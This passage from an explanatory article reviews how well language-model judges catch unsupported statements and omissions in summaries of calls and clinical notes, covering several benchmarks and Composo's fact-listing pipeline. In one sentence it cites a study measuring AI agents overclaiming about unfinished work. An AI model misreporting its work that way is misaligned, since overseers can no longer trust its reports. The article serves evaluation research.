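- The third uses an entailment model to test whether the transcript supports the summary.
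- The fourth combines the scores from the second and third layers.

This order saves work, but the later layers then depend on the first. As described, the search for similar passages starts from sentences with a mismatch. "Abdomen soft on examination" has no name, date or amount that could be mismatched, so a detector that examined only mismatched sentences would skip it.

In the published test, Gupta and colleagues ran the detector on 76 items that people had labelled. It flagged all six faulty items and wrongly flagged one of the 70 correct ones. Six errors are too few to establish a detection rate, because a checker that catches only two-thirds of errors would still catch all six about 9% of the time.

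NatWest's production figures instead measure how much advisers edit the summaries. In a two-week sample of more than 300, advisers left 89% unedited and made major corrections to 1%. These figures don't show how many summaries were accurate, because an adviser who overlooks an error also leaves the summary unedited. As well as using the detector, the bank has advisers review every summary before it goes into the customer's record. It also stopped summarising conversations that lasted less than three minutes or had fewer than 50 words, because their summaries contained more invented material.

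### Code and language models on the same calls

In *VAmoS Part Deux*, Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) directly compared code with language models. Their company, Veris AI, built a test in which AI voice agents answer simulated calls to an electricity company's billing line. The checks cover what the agent said and did, not a summary of the call, but some closely resemble checking a summary, such as whether the agent stated a particular amount when discussing the balance.

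The code searched for patterns of words and converted spoken numbers into figures. The language models received the same evidence and a precise specification for each check, which gave the expected value, the allowed difference from it, the topic, and the part of the call to examine. On 744 checks from 97 calls, one model agreed with the code 99.1% of the time and the other 98.9%. With the checks combined into one verdict per call, each model agreed with the code on 85 of the 88 calls that could be scored. Agreement fell from about 99% to 97% because small errors accumulate, as in the 20-claim example.

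These rates measure agreement with the code, not accuracy, because the code makes mistakes too. The researchers reviewed the 15 disagreements between the code and the two language models, and found that the language model was right in seven and the code in eight. All the code's errors came from interpreting speech, such as misreading spoken postal codes and confusing the number of instalments with the length of a payment plan in months. The language models overlooked a clause, missed that an agent had switched a setting off and on again, and once gave a verdict that contradicted the evidence they had quoted.

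Because the two methods fail on different things, a disagreement between them is a good reason to have a person review the call. With either model, a person would have reviewed three of the 88 calls. Failing every call that either method rejects would catch more errors, but it would also include both methods' false alarms. Neither approach helps when both methods make the same mistake. The review covered only the disagreements, so it doesn't show how often that happened.

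A summary checker would also have a harder job because it has to work out the correct amount from the conversation, while Meyer and colleagues knew it from the simulated account.

The comparison also supports asking narrow questions. When a language model judged the same calls against requirements in ordinary prose, it agreed with the code on 76 of the 88. With precise checks and matching evidence, it agreed on 85, but the wording and the evidence changed together, so either could be responsible for the improvement.

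### Asking the same judge several times

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so a checker can run several times on the same claim and use the majority verdict. Three runs cost three times as much as one, but a two-to-one split also shows the reader that a claim is doubtful.

Running the same checker several times and taking the majority answer usually improves accuracy only a little. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open models judge whether summaries were consistent with their source documents. Taking the majority of three runs raised balanced accuracy from 59.1% to 61.4% for the weakest model and from 79.4% to 80.6% for the strongest. If the strongest model's errors had been independent between runs, three votes would have raised its accuracy to roughly 89%, so it was mostly making the same mistakes each time. Forcing the models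 to give the same answer every time slightly lowered their accuracy.

Asking a judge model the same question repeatedly and taking the majority vote mainly brings the result closer to that model's usual answer, which can be wrong. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to choose the better of two answers, 50 times for each pair. On average, it took 11 votes to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of all 50. Rewording the prompt while keeping its meaning changed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested.

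Taking a majority vote across repeated checks corrects less when the checker is a newer model. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed 774 cases eight times each, judging whether AI agents had been honest about unfinished work. All eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time.

A judge can give consistent verdicts and still be wrong. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared two small judges that each scored the same answers three times. The one that repeated its scores more often (97.3% against 92.3%) agreed less with human ratings. A judge that passes "Takes warfarin" just because the word "warfarin" appears in the transcript will probably pass it on every vote, so the reader will see a unanimous verdict.

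## How well does a checker catch statements the call does not support?

Published scores for this task range from barely above chance to higher than a single physician's. The lowest come from a test on conversations, where people had marked errors that a summariser made naturally. The highest come from tests on written hospital records, and some of those scores measure something other than catching errors. None of the tests below used recordings of real high-stakes calls.

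### Errors in summaries of chats

Ramnath and colleagues tested four LLM judges on the 192 chat summaries that their annotators had checked for ten types of error. The two strongest judges were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. Each judge read the chat, the summary and a few worked examples, then decided whether each sentence of the summary contained an unsupported statement. Each judge did this five times, and the researchers combined its answers into a verdict on each sentence and on the whole summary.

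GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the summaries using four definitions of an unsupported statement. The simplest covered anything that contradicts the chat or adds to it, and the most detailed used the paper's own error types. Depending on the definition, GPT-5 reached a balanced accuracy of 62.9% to 67.2% on whole summaries, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 64.8% to 68.4%. For example, a judge that flagged 56% of the faulty summaries and 20% of the correct ones would score 68%. On single sentences, the two judges scored lower, at 58% to 62%, which suggests they could flag a faulty summary without finding the faulty sentence.

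In a second experiment, the judges looked for one type of error at a time. The table gives their balanced accuracy on whole summaries, with examples from the nurse's call.

| Error type | Example | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong turn sequence | "Nurse advised against ibuprofen, then suggested it" | 78% | 73% |
| Viewpoint distortion | "Allergic to penicillin" for "reports a rash" | 78% | 57% |
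| Extrinsic context | "Husband takes warfarin for an irregular heartbeat" | 73% | 73% |
| Speaker misattribution | "Caller suggested ibuprofen" | 71% | 73% |
| Wrong linking | "Takes warfarin" | 69% | 54% |
| Extrinsic conversation | "Abdomen soft on examination" | 63% | 65% |
| Changed meaning | The rash becomes a "severe reaction" | 55% | 52% |

Both judges performed close to chance at detecting changed meaning. Ramnath and colleagues suspect that the models tolerate shifts in meaning more readily than the annotators, who applied what the researchers call a moderately harsh standard. Some of the misses may therefore be disagreements about how large a shift counts as an error. That explanation is less convincing for wrong linking, because whether the caller or her husband takes warfarin is a question of fact. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 54% on these errors.

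The researchers did little to refine their prompts, so better wording might have raised the scores. They also did not check the judges' reasons, so a judge that flagged the right summary for the wrong reason still got credit.

### Claims about contact-centre calls

The results in *FECT* look much better. The paper comes from Cresta, a company that sells AI software to contact centres, and its claims are one-sentence answers to questions a business might ask about its calls. One example is "The customer chose the plan for specific dentist coverage". A reader has to infer this from the conversation, in which the customer mentions a particular dentist and then asks to switch plans. Cresta could not publish its customers' calls, so the researchers generated artificial ones with similar features.

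The researchers first had to get people to agree on the labels. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Two annotators working without instructions reached 0.28. The researchers then wrote a guideline telling annotators to break each claim into parts and check the concrete words, the descriptions, any feelings the claim attributed to the customer, and finally the connection between the parts. This raised kappa to 0.58.

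Agreement reached 0.82 only after the researchers removed 84 claims on which reasonable people could differ, 31 about feelings and 53 about how two things were connected. In one of the paper's examples, a customer says she is concerned that her insurance card has not arrived, and the annotators could not agree whether this meant she was "frustrated". The final collection has 345 factual claims and 65 that are not factual, for a total of 410.

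Seventeen models then judged the claims, ten times with each prompt. The researchers scored them by F1, which combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged claims that really are faulty:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

OpenAI's o1 had the best score, 0.86, with a detection rate of 83% and a precision of 88%. It caught about 54 of the 65 faulty claims and wrongly flagged about 7 of the 345 correct ones. Its balanced accuracy was about 90%, far above any result in the chat test.

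The researchers had adjusted the layout of the winning prompt for o1 only. With a plain prompt, o1 caught about 70% of the faulty claims and its F1 fell to 0.80. The winning prompt also sets a fairly lenient standard for claims about feelings and motives. If a customer discusses a slow delivery and then asks how to file a complaint, the judge should accept the claim that the delay annoyed her. That seems reasonable for market research, but an insurer recording why a customer cancelled a policy might want firmer evidence.

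The checker with the highest F1 may not be the best choice for high-stakes calls, because F1 gives misses and false alarms similar weight. Claude Sonnet 3.7 with a plain prompt had a lower F1 of 0.82 but caught 92% of the faulty claims. It would have missed about 5 of the 65, compared with 11 for o1, and raised about 20 false alarms, compared with 7 for o1. An organisation with enough reviewers to check the extra false alarms might well prefer Sonnet.

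Small models can miss most errors while raising few false alarms. GPT-4.1-mini, given a plain prompt and asked to explain its reasoning, was right about 96% of the claims it flagged, the highest precision in the study, but it caught only 41% of the faulty claims. Reviewers who saw only its flags would find almost all of them justified and have no reason to suspect that it had missed more than half of the errors.

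### Meetings and news articles

In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) compared prompted language models with smaller models trained to detect unsupported statements. They used four collections of summaries with human labels, only one of which was based on speech, from meeting transcripts. Several of the researchers work at Vectara, which makes one of the specialised detectors.

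On the meetings, the open model Qwen-2.5 72B had the highest balanced accuracy, 83.4%, followed by GPT-4o with 81.6%. GPT-4o had the highest average across all four collections, 77.4%. The hardest collection was FaithBench, where the best score was 68.8%. It contains ten AI-written summaries of each of 75 articles, which were chosen because existing detectors disagreed about their summaries.

Splitting summaries into claims did not help the strongest models in this comparison. GPT-4o averaged 73.0% when it judged lists of claims and 77.4% when it judged whole summaries with the best prompt. The prompts also differed, which may explain part of the gap, but Bespoke-MiniCheck, the strongest specialised detector, also did slightly better on whole summaries (73.5% against 71.2%). Some smaller detectors did better on claims. A reviewer may still prefer claim-by-claim verdicts because they show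 where to look, but an organisation shouldn't assume they are more accurate.

The researchers then tested their method, FaithJudge, which shows the judge the other nine summaries of the same article with the errors that people had marked in them. On FaithBench, this raised the balanced accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini to 84.0%. The model caught 322 of 396 faulty summaries and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 correct ones. However, the method only works if people have already annotated several summaries of the same source. An organisation could use it to compare summarisers on a fixed set of old calls, but not to check the summary of a call that has just ended.

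### True but never said

*Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* sets a harder task, in which the model has to describe each error in a summary. The researchers tested four models from 2024 on 1,405 written texts with summaries. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found 67% of the errors, and 66% of the errors it reported were real (F1 of 0.67). Without instructions to reason step by step, it found only 26% of the errors.

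The researchers then studied 150 errors that each model had missed. The most common kind was information that was true but absent from the source. In one example, the text says that a Japanese spacecraft landed on an asteroid, and the summary correctly names the asteroid as Ryugu, although the text never does. To test whether the checker missed such additions because they were true, the researchers replaced them with similar but false information. The checker had missed all of the originals, but it caught 88.1% of the false versions.

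This suggests that the models were partly checking the summary against their own knowledge instead of the source. The FaithBench results fit the same pattern. FaithJudge passed 50 of the 84 summaries that annotators had marked as containing additions that were true but not in the article.

A model's training covers what consultation notes usually contain and what doses are normal, but not the facts of a particular call, such as whether the caller's abdomen was soft. If a nurse recommends ibuprofen without mentioning a dose and the summary adds "400 mg up to three times a day", a checker may well pass it because that is a common adult dose. The nurse might have had a reason to suggest less. A checker would probably flag a dose ten times higher.

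The study also found that asking a model to list every error, and failing the summary if it listed any, gave better results than asking whether the summary was consistent. The yes-or-no question produced fewer false alarms but missed more faulty summaries. The researchers think that listing the errors may have made the models read more thoroughly.

### Errors planted on purpose

Researchers can also create an answer key by adding errors to correct summaries. *Halluverse-M3* (Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to insert one error into each summary of an everyday dialogue. Each error swapped a name, changed a relationship such as the order of events, or added an invented statement. Two native speakers of each language in the dataset confirmed the result.

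In English, GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, 80.2%. It scored 90.1% on swapped names, 79.0% on changed relationships and 67.6% on invented statements. Accuracy was lower in Arabic (76.0%), Turkish (75.1%) and Hindi (71.6%).

The paper describes the task as detection, but the model knew there was an error and only had to say which of the three types it was, so these figures are not detection rates. It saw the original summary next to the altered one and did not need the dialogue. A validation agent has no correct summary to compare with, and much of the time there is no error to find. GPT-4o had also planted the errors, which the researchers acknowledge may have given it an advantage. The study does show that the ranking of the three types was the same in all four languages, and that an organisation handling calls in Hindi should not rely on results from English.

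### The favourable results from hospital records

Much of the optimism about automated checking comes from medicine. The largest medical study, *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), describes a checker that compares a summary of a hospital stay with the patient's electronic record. It compares each statement with up to 50 facts from the record and labels it "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed". The checker used the same language model that had written the summaries, Llama 3.1 70B.

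Twenty-five clinicians spent a combined 1,618 hours on the answer key. Three of them labelled each of 13,290 statements about 100 patients. The majority label became the correct answer, and additional doctors settled cases without one. On AI-written summaries, the checker agreed with this key on 92.7% of whole sentences and 88.8% of single claims, while individual clinicians agreed with one another on 84.7% and 88.5%, respectively. These figures come from the preprint, and a journal version followed in December 2025, according to PhysioNet, which hosts the data.

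The comparison makes the checker look slightly better than it is. A majority vote cancels out some individual mistakes, so it is easier to agree with than a single clinician. Agreement also tends to be high when most statements are correct. In the paper's worked example, the checker judged 27 of 30 statements to be supported. If those judgments were right and the example was typical, a program that approved every statement would have agreed with the clinicians 90% of the time.

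Clinicians agreed far less about errors. Among statements that at least one of the three marked as unsupported, their agreement was between 31% and 34%. If that figure is an average over pairs of clinicians, it is close to the 33% we would see if only one clinician objected to each statement, because only one of the three pairs would then agree. In that case, the majority vote would overrule the objector. The answer key is therefore least certain for unsupported statements, which are the ones a checker is meant to catch.

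The checker also did worse on summaries written by the hospital's own doctors, who knew things that were not in the available notes. Even when the researchers treated "not supported" and "not addressed" as one answer, agreement was about 79%. A checker would face the same problem with a letter that uses information from a customer file the checker cannot see.

*Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared scores for whole summaries instead of verdicts on individual statements. Seven physicians had rated AI summaries of patient records on nine qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness, organisation and brevity. On 40 test summaries, the researchers compared the physicians' median scores with the median scores from seven runs of o3-mini. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores match perfectly, was 0.818. The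 model took 22 seconds and cost about five cents per summary, while a physician took about ten minutes.

That is good evidence that a model can rate summaries much as physicians do, which would help an organisation compare two summarisers. It does not show that the model detects a given error. Two reviewers can both give a note four out of five for accuracy while objecting to different sentences, and only one may have spotted the wrong drug. The correlation also covers all nine qualities, so part of it can come from the model giving low scores to badly organised summaries.

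The third study, *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2026), used a jury of ten language models. Senior physicians picked three key facts for each of 30 hospital patients, such as a new diagnosis or an essential follow-up appointment, and the jury voted on whether AI-written discharge summaries included them. The jury's agreement with the majority vote of seven physicians, measured by kappa, was 0.81 for summaries from one system and 0.75 for those from another. A single physician's agreement with the other six averaged 0.67 on the first system's summaries.

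The jury beat a single physician at judging whether a summary included a known fact. That only tests for missing content, so a summary could include all three facts and still contain an invented examination. The jury also looked for statements that contradicted the key facts, and it caught some subtle ones, such as a summary that described a switch between two blood-thinning drugs as the start of a new treatment. But the researchers did not compare its verdicts on contradictions with the seven physicians' votes, so the kappa of 0.81 does not cover them.

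*Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, a study of summaries of cancer research, comes closer to the task of a validation agent because its five models accepted or rejected individual facts. They checked each fact against a paper's title and abstract. The models agreed most with human experts (kappa 0.67) when at least four of the five had to accept a fact. The experts' agreement with one another was only 0.36 to 0.43. Using more models also reduced the share of claims that the models accepted but the experts considered invented.

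All four studies used written sources. A medical record can be messy and out of date, but it usually consists of statements about a named patient. A checker working from a call first has to determine who "he" refers to and whether a nurse who made a suggestion still agreed with it by the end.

### Why the figures disagree

The tests differ in ways that affect the score before any model has read a word.

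| Test | Where the errors came from | Share that was faulty | Borderline cases | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramnath and colleagues | A summariser's own mistakes | 70% of summaries | Kept | 68% balanced accuracy |
| *FECT* | A model's own mistakes | 16% of claims | Removed | F1 of 0.86, or about 90% balanced accuracy |
| Tamber and colleagues, on FaithBench | Ten models' own mistakes, on articles chosen to be hard | 66% of summaries | Removed | 69% balanced accuracy, or 84% with annotated examples |
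| *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* | A summariser's own mistakes | 80% of summaries | Removed | F1 of 0.67 for describing each error |
| Abdaljalil and colleagues | Planted by GPT-4o | All summaries | Removed | 80% accuracy in naming the type of error |

A checker in use has to handle borderline cases. Researchers can reasonably remove them from a test, because nobody can mark a judge right or wrong on a question with no agreed answer. The 84 claims that Cresta's researchers set aside were about 17% of the total and concerned feelings and reasons, which matter a good deal in a complaint or a helpline call. Among borderline cases, FaithJudge flagged 38 of the 67 summaries that annotators had called questionable and passed the other 29. The chat test was the only one of the five that kept its borderline cases, which probably explains part of its low scores.

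The answer key can also miss real errors. For the study of written texts, the researchers began with 500 summaries that earlier annotators had marked as consistent. A language model then suggested possible errors, and people who reviewed the suggestions found at least one real error in 128 of the 500 summaries. If the researchers had kept the old labels, they would have marked a judge wrong for catching those errors.

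A checker scores lower on subtle errors, and planted errors may be less subtle than natural ones. The effect can be large. In the same study, the model caught most of the errors it had missed once the added details were swapped from true to false. An organisation that tests its checker by planting absurd doses will get a higher detection rate than it will see on a summariser's own mistakes, which tend to sound plausible.

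The share of faulty items strongly affects F1. In Cresta's collection, about one claim in six was faulty. If only one in 50 were faulty and o1 kept the same detection and false-alarm rates, then out of 1,000 claims it would catch about 17 of the 20 errors and raise about 21 false alarms, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. Its F1 would fall from 0.86 to just under 0.6, although it would be no worse at recognising an error. Balanced accuracy does not depend on the share of faulty items, so it is safer to compare across tests.

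Newer models did better when tested on Cresta's claims with the same plain prompt. F1 rose from 0.70 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 0.82 for version 3.7 and 0.83 for version 4. But the chat test used the newest judges and produced some of the lowest scores, so the material and the labels must account for much of the gap between tests.

Those judges are more than a year old. Fox and colleagues used newer models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, when they counted errors in medical notes, but they had no independent list of all the errors, so they could not calculate a detection rate.

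## Can a checker notice what the summary leaves out?

A checker can test the statement "Abdomen soft on examination" by searching the transcript for an examination and finding that the nurse said she could not do one. It can't catch the missing penicillin reaction this way, because the summary has no statement about it to check. To notice that omission, the checker has to work out from the transcript what the summary should contain, then look for each item in the summary.

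### Missing lines are harder to spot than added ones

Language models struggle to notice omissions even in a much simpler task. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, then asked for the missing lines. The texts were poems, number sequences and proposed changes to software. A short program could solve the task perfectly by comparing the two versions. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 of 71.2%. It scored 87.3% on poems and 30.9% on software changes.

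Models found added lines far more easily than removed ones. When the researchers inserted lines from *Harry Potter* into the poems, three models scored about 99%. The same models scored 73.5%, 32.8% and 30.2% at finding removed lines. A line of *Harry Potter* stands out in a poem, so the comparison probably exaggerates the difference.

Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which these models relate each piece of text to the others, because a removed line leaves no text for attention to pick out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3% when the researchers marked every gap with the words "missing line", which supports this explanation. A checker can't rely on such markers, because whoever placed them would already have to know where the gaps were.

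Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests a checker may struggle to notice when a summary lacks a single important fact. Reasoning before answering helped a little, raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average from 66.9% to 69.6%.

These models are now old, and the leaderboard on the website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* lists no newer ones. A test with images suggests that the weakness has not disappeared. For *MissingBench-Verified* (2026), researchers removed an essential part of a pictured object and asked nine recent models whether the part was visible. The models correctly answered "no" in 40% to 70% of cases, while people were right 97.6% of the time.

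Summaries reword what people said and are meant to leave out most of it, so a checker also has to decide which omissions matter.

### Eight judges and 500 pairs of notes

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test on notes of conversations. It comes from the Composo team that counted errors in the notes of three commercial scribes, and it uses the same kinds of staged consultation. For each consultation, a model listed the facts established in the transcript, and other models audited the list. The researchers used the list to repair a note until it covered those facts. They then made copies of the repaired note, each with exactly one error added.

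Of the resulting 500 pairs, 298 have a fact removed and 202 have a statement added or altered. The main tests used 495 pairs from 112 consultations.

The researchers built eight single-pass judges, one for each combination of three two-way choices. Each judge either checked only whether the transcript supported the note, or also checked whether anything important was missing. It gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10. It judged each note either once or eight times, with the eight answers combined. All eight judges used the same GPT-family model, which had to answer without reasoning first.

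The main measure was paired discrimination, which tests whether the judge scores a flawed note below its clean twin:

paired discrimination = share of pairs in which the flawed note scores lower + half the share of ties

The design that did best on omissions scored the flawed note lower in 43% of pairs and gave both notes the same score in 41%. Counting each tie as half gives a result of about 0.63, compared with 0.5 for a judge that guesses.

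| What the judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Paired, added or altered | Paired, missing | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only | Yes/no | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support only | Yes/no | 8 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support only | Score | 1 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support only | Score | 8 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
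| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Every design did well on added or altered content, scoring 0.79 to 0.94. They scored only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions, where the simplest judge was exactly at chance.

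Even the omission results overstate how useful these judges would be, because a real note has no complete version to compare it with. Suppose a judge gives a complete note 8.6 and the same note with an omission 8.4. It has ordered the pair correctly, but if it gives another complete note 8.2, no cut-off will flag the flawed note and pass both complete ones. The last two columns of the table give the results when a judge sees one note at a time. The strongest design flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of clean notes, a difference that could be due to chance.

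Fox and colleagues checked half of this result against labels from outside the study, using 300 texts from MEDEC, a collection of clinical writing in which physicians have labelled errors. The strongest design caught 51.3% of the faulty texts when it wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ones. MEDEC has no transcripts, so the judge was looking for statements that seemed medically wrong rather than comparing a note with a call. MEDEC also has no omissions, so the omission results have no equivalent outside check.

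The researchers also ran two of the designs on a model from a different company, Gemini 3.1 Pro. It scored 0.95 and 0.96 on added or altered content, against 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions, so the gap remained. But the better design flagged about 20% of notes with an omission and only 2% of clean notes. With the same prompt, the GPT-family model had flagged 4.7% and 5.7%, respectively. The near-total failure on single notes was therefore specific to one model at one setting. Gemini's reasoning cannot be switched off completely, so either the model or the reasoning could explain the improvement.

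### Better instructions helped only a little

In the table, the single yes/no judge flagged 9.6% of notes with an omission. Telling it to look for omissions raised this to 40.3%, but also raised its false alarms from 8.9% to 31.8%, so the instruction mostly made it more willing to flag any note. Asking for a score reduced both rates. Asking eight times raised the best paired result from 0.59 to 0.63.

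The prompt for Composo's own production judge stated that omissions are not errors, which allowed a more precise test of wording. With that statement, the judge flagged 16.4% of the notes that had an omission. Deleting it lowered the rate to 13.1%, and replacing it with an instruction to flag important omissions raised the rate to 25.6%. The false-alarm rate was 12.1% with all three versions. Fox and colleagues call a checker usable only if that rate is 10% or lower, so they don't count the improvement as a success. An organisation with enough reviewers might still find the new instruction worthwhile.

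The researchers then used an optimiser, GEPA, to search for a better prompt. GEPA runs a prompt on examples, has a model read the mistakes and rewrite the prompt, and keeps the new version if it scores better. Its rewrite of the strongest design improved paired discrimination by 0.004 on consultations not used in the search, far less than the normal variation between runs.

The wording of the prompt mattered much more in *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025). The researchers removed a step from short AI-written explanations of moral judgements about pictures, then asked models whether the explanation contained an error. Models caught 31% of the omissions when asked a general question. When the prompt set out the types of error, they caught 79%, and false alarms stayed at 20%. When the prompt focused on omissions, they caught 90% but also flagged half of the sound explanations.

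One likely reason for the difference is that a missing step can leave an explanation's conclusion visibly unsupported, whereas a note without the penicillin reaction still reads normally. Even so, omissions were the hardest type of error for all six models Park and colleagues tested. When they ran one checker five times on the same explanations, it failed to find 58% of the omissions in any of the runs, though it caught every contradiction every time.

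### Listing the facts first

Fact listing replaces the open question "is anything missing?" with a series of narrow ones. For the nurse's call, the version that Fox and colleagues built as a pipeline would go like this:

1. A model reads the transcript alone and lists the medically important facts, including "Penicillin gives the caller a rash". It never sees the note, so the note can't influence the list.
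2. Another model removes duplicates and facts that the transcript does not support. It also grades how important each remaining fact is, and should grade the penicillin reaction as critical.
3. A model takes each fact in turn and decides whether the note records it fully, partly or not at all. The penicillin reaction is absent.
4. A second look at the absent facts guards against a mention that the model overlooked.
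5. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent, and names the fact.

The other version fits in a single model call. Its prompt, which GEPA produced during an early search, instructs the model to list the transcript's facts and check each one against the note before giving a score. It performed poorly at first because the model had no room to write out or reason through a list. With a large reasoning budget, it scored most clean notes at exactly 10, so the researchers flagged any note that scored lower. They ran it three times and used the majority verdict.

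| | Pipeline | Single call |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Clean notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Notes missing a critical fact flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Paired discrimination on added or altered content | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the reviewer receives | The missing fact and its importance | A score below 10 |

The single call finds more omissions for about a tenth of the price. The pipeline raises fewer false alarms, and a reviewer can act on its flag at once by checking whether the note mentions penicillin. With only a score of 9, the reviewer has to reread the whole transcript.

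The pipeline also needs a separate checker for unsupported statements. The list only tests for missing facts, so a note that includes every listed fact and one invented examination would still get full marks.

Both versions miss most omissions. Suppose 150 of 1,000 notes omit something important. The pipeline would flag 37 of them along with 23 complete notes, and 12% of the notes it passed would have an omission. The single call would flag 55 along with 53 complete notes, and about 11% of the notes it passed would have an omission. Without any check, the figure would be 15%. The flag rates come from notes with one planted error, and both versions raised many more false alarms on real scribes' notes.

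### The list alone is not enough

An ordinary judge's paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63 when it was given the pipeline's list of facts but still asked for one overall score. The simplest version of the pipeline, which gives a separate verdict on each fact, reached 0.79 on the same notes. Having the list therefore accounted for 0.06 of the 0.22 improvement, and judging each fact separately accounted for the rest.

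Averaging the separate verdicts loses much of that benefit. The pipeline checked about 38 facts per note, so one missing fact barely changes the average. Clean notes covered 95.3% of the listed facts, and notes with an omission covered 92.9%. On a subset of notes that no optimiser had seen, a cut-off on this average caught 7.6% of the omissions, while flagging any absent critical fact caught 20.6%. Both methods had a false-alarm rate of 2.1%.

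A checker can also make the opposite mistake and treat every fact as essential. Fox and colleagues tried a basic fact-listing method that listed about 62 facts per consultation and flagged any note that missed one. It flagged 98.7% of the clean notes. Even the full pipeline flagged 35.7% of clean notes when facts of middling importance were added to its rule, though this raised detection to 59.0%.

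### When the fact survives somewhere else

Both versions of fact listing fail when a fact appears only in the wrong section of a note. In a longer note of the nurse's call, penicillin might be missing from the "Allergies" section and appear only under "Plan", as a drug the caller should avoid because it gives her a rash. A check for whether the note records the reaction will pass, but someone who reads only the "Allergies" section will miss it.

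The benchmark has 57 omissions of this kind. The pipeline flagged none of them, and the single call flagged four, about as many as its false-alarm rate would produce by chance. When the summary left the fact out entirely, the single call caught 53.3% of the omissions.

These cases may not be omissions at all, since the information is still in the note. Fox and colleagues reply that the surviving mention usually appears under a different heading, as it did in 55 of the 61 cases they built. In 37 of the 61, though, it was in the assessment or plan, where anyone reading the whole note would find it. Leaving out all 61 raises the pipeline's detection rate from 24.6% to 30.5% and the single call's from 36.9% to 44.1%, so these cases explain only a small part of what the methods miss.

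The problem probably matters less for a three-sentence call summary than for a long medical note with headings. The researchers suggest checking each section separately, but they have not tested this.

### More reasoning closes part of the gap

Fox and colleagues had the eight judges answer without reasoning, to match the cost and speed limits of checkers in use. They later tested several prompts with a large reasoning budget on consultations that no optimiser had seen. The table gives paired discrimination on omissions.

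| Prompt | No reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain judge, support and completeness | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| The same judge with the pipeline's list of facts | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Hand-written omission judge with eight examples | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| GEPA's fact-listing prompt | 0.55 | 0.67 |

With reasoning, the plain judge's score rose about halfway to the 0.79 that the simplest pipeline reached without reasoning in its fact checks. The judges also got better at detecting added and altered content, so the gap between detecting those errors and detecting omissions did not close. The optimiser ran all its candidate prompts without reasoning, so its failure doesn't show what a search with reasoning would find.

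A reasoning model may not need explicit instructions to list facts. With reasoning, the plain prompt did as well as the fact-listing prompt on pairs (0.67 for both). The researchers did not test whether the plain prompt would also give clean notes a perfect 10, which would allow an equally useful cut-off, but on Gemini it did something similar. When they flagged every score below 10, the plain prompt caught 44.9% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 9.6% of clean ones. They found this cut-off after seeing the scores, so it may not work elsewhere.

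The evidence for the pipeline is stronger. When Gemini checked the facts, the pipeline scored 0.80 to 0.82 on pairs, compared with 0.67 for Gemini as a plain judge on the same notes. At the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%, the pipeline caught 22.1% of the omissions and the plain judge caught 16.5%.

### How independent is the evidence?

Composo sells evaluation tools, and its researchers designed the pipeline. They published the test pairs, prompts and verdicts so others can repeat the analysis, and they reported that their company's production judge was among those that failed.

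A more serious concern is that the researchers built the test by listing facts from transcripts, which is also how the pipeline works. The basic version of fact listing used different prompts and a different model to draw up its list, and it reached 0.80 on the same pairs. That rules out shared prompts as the explanation, but any method that lists facts still resembles how the researchers built the test. A physician who co-wrote the paper also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the strongest ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which, and agreed with the pipeline every time.

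Other researchers have found the same imbalance outside medicine. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewed lists of acceptable answers that contained planted mistakes. The models caught wrongly added items six to seven times as often as missing ones.

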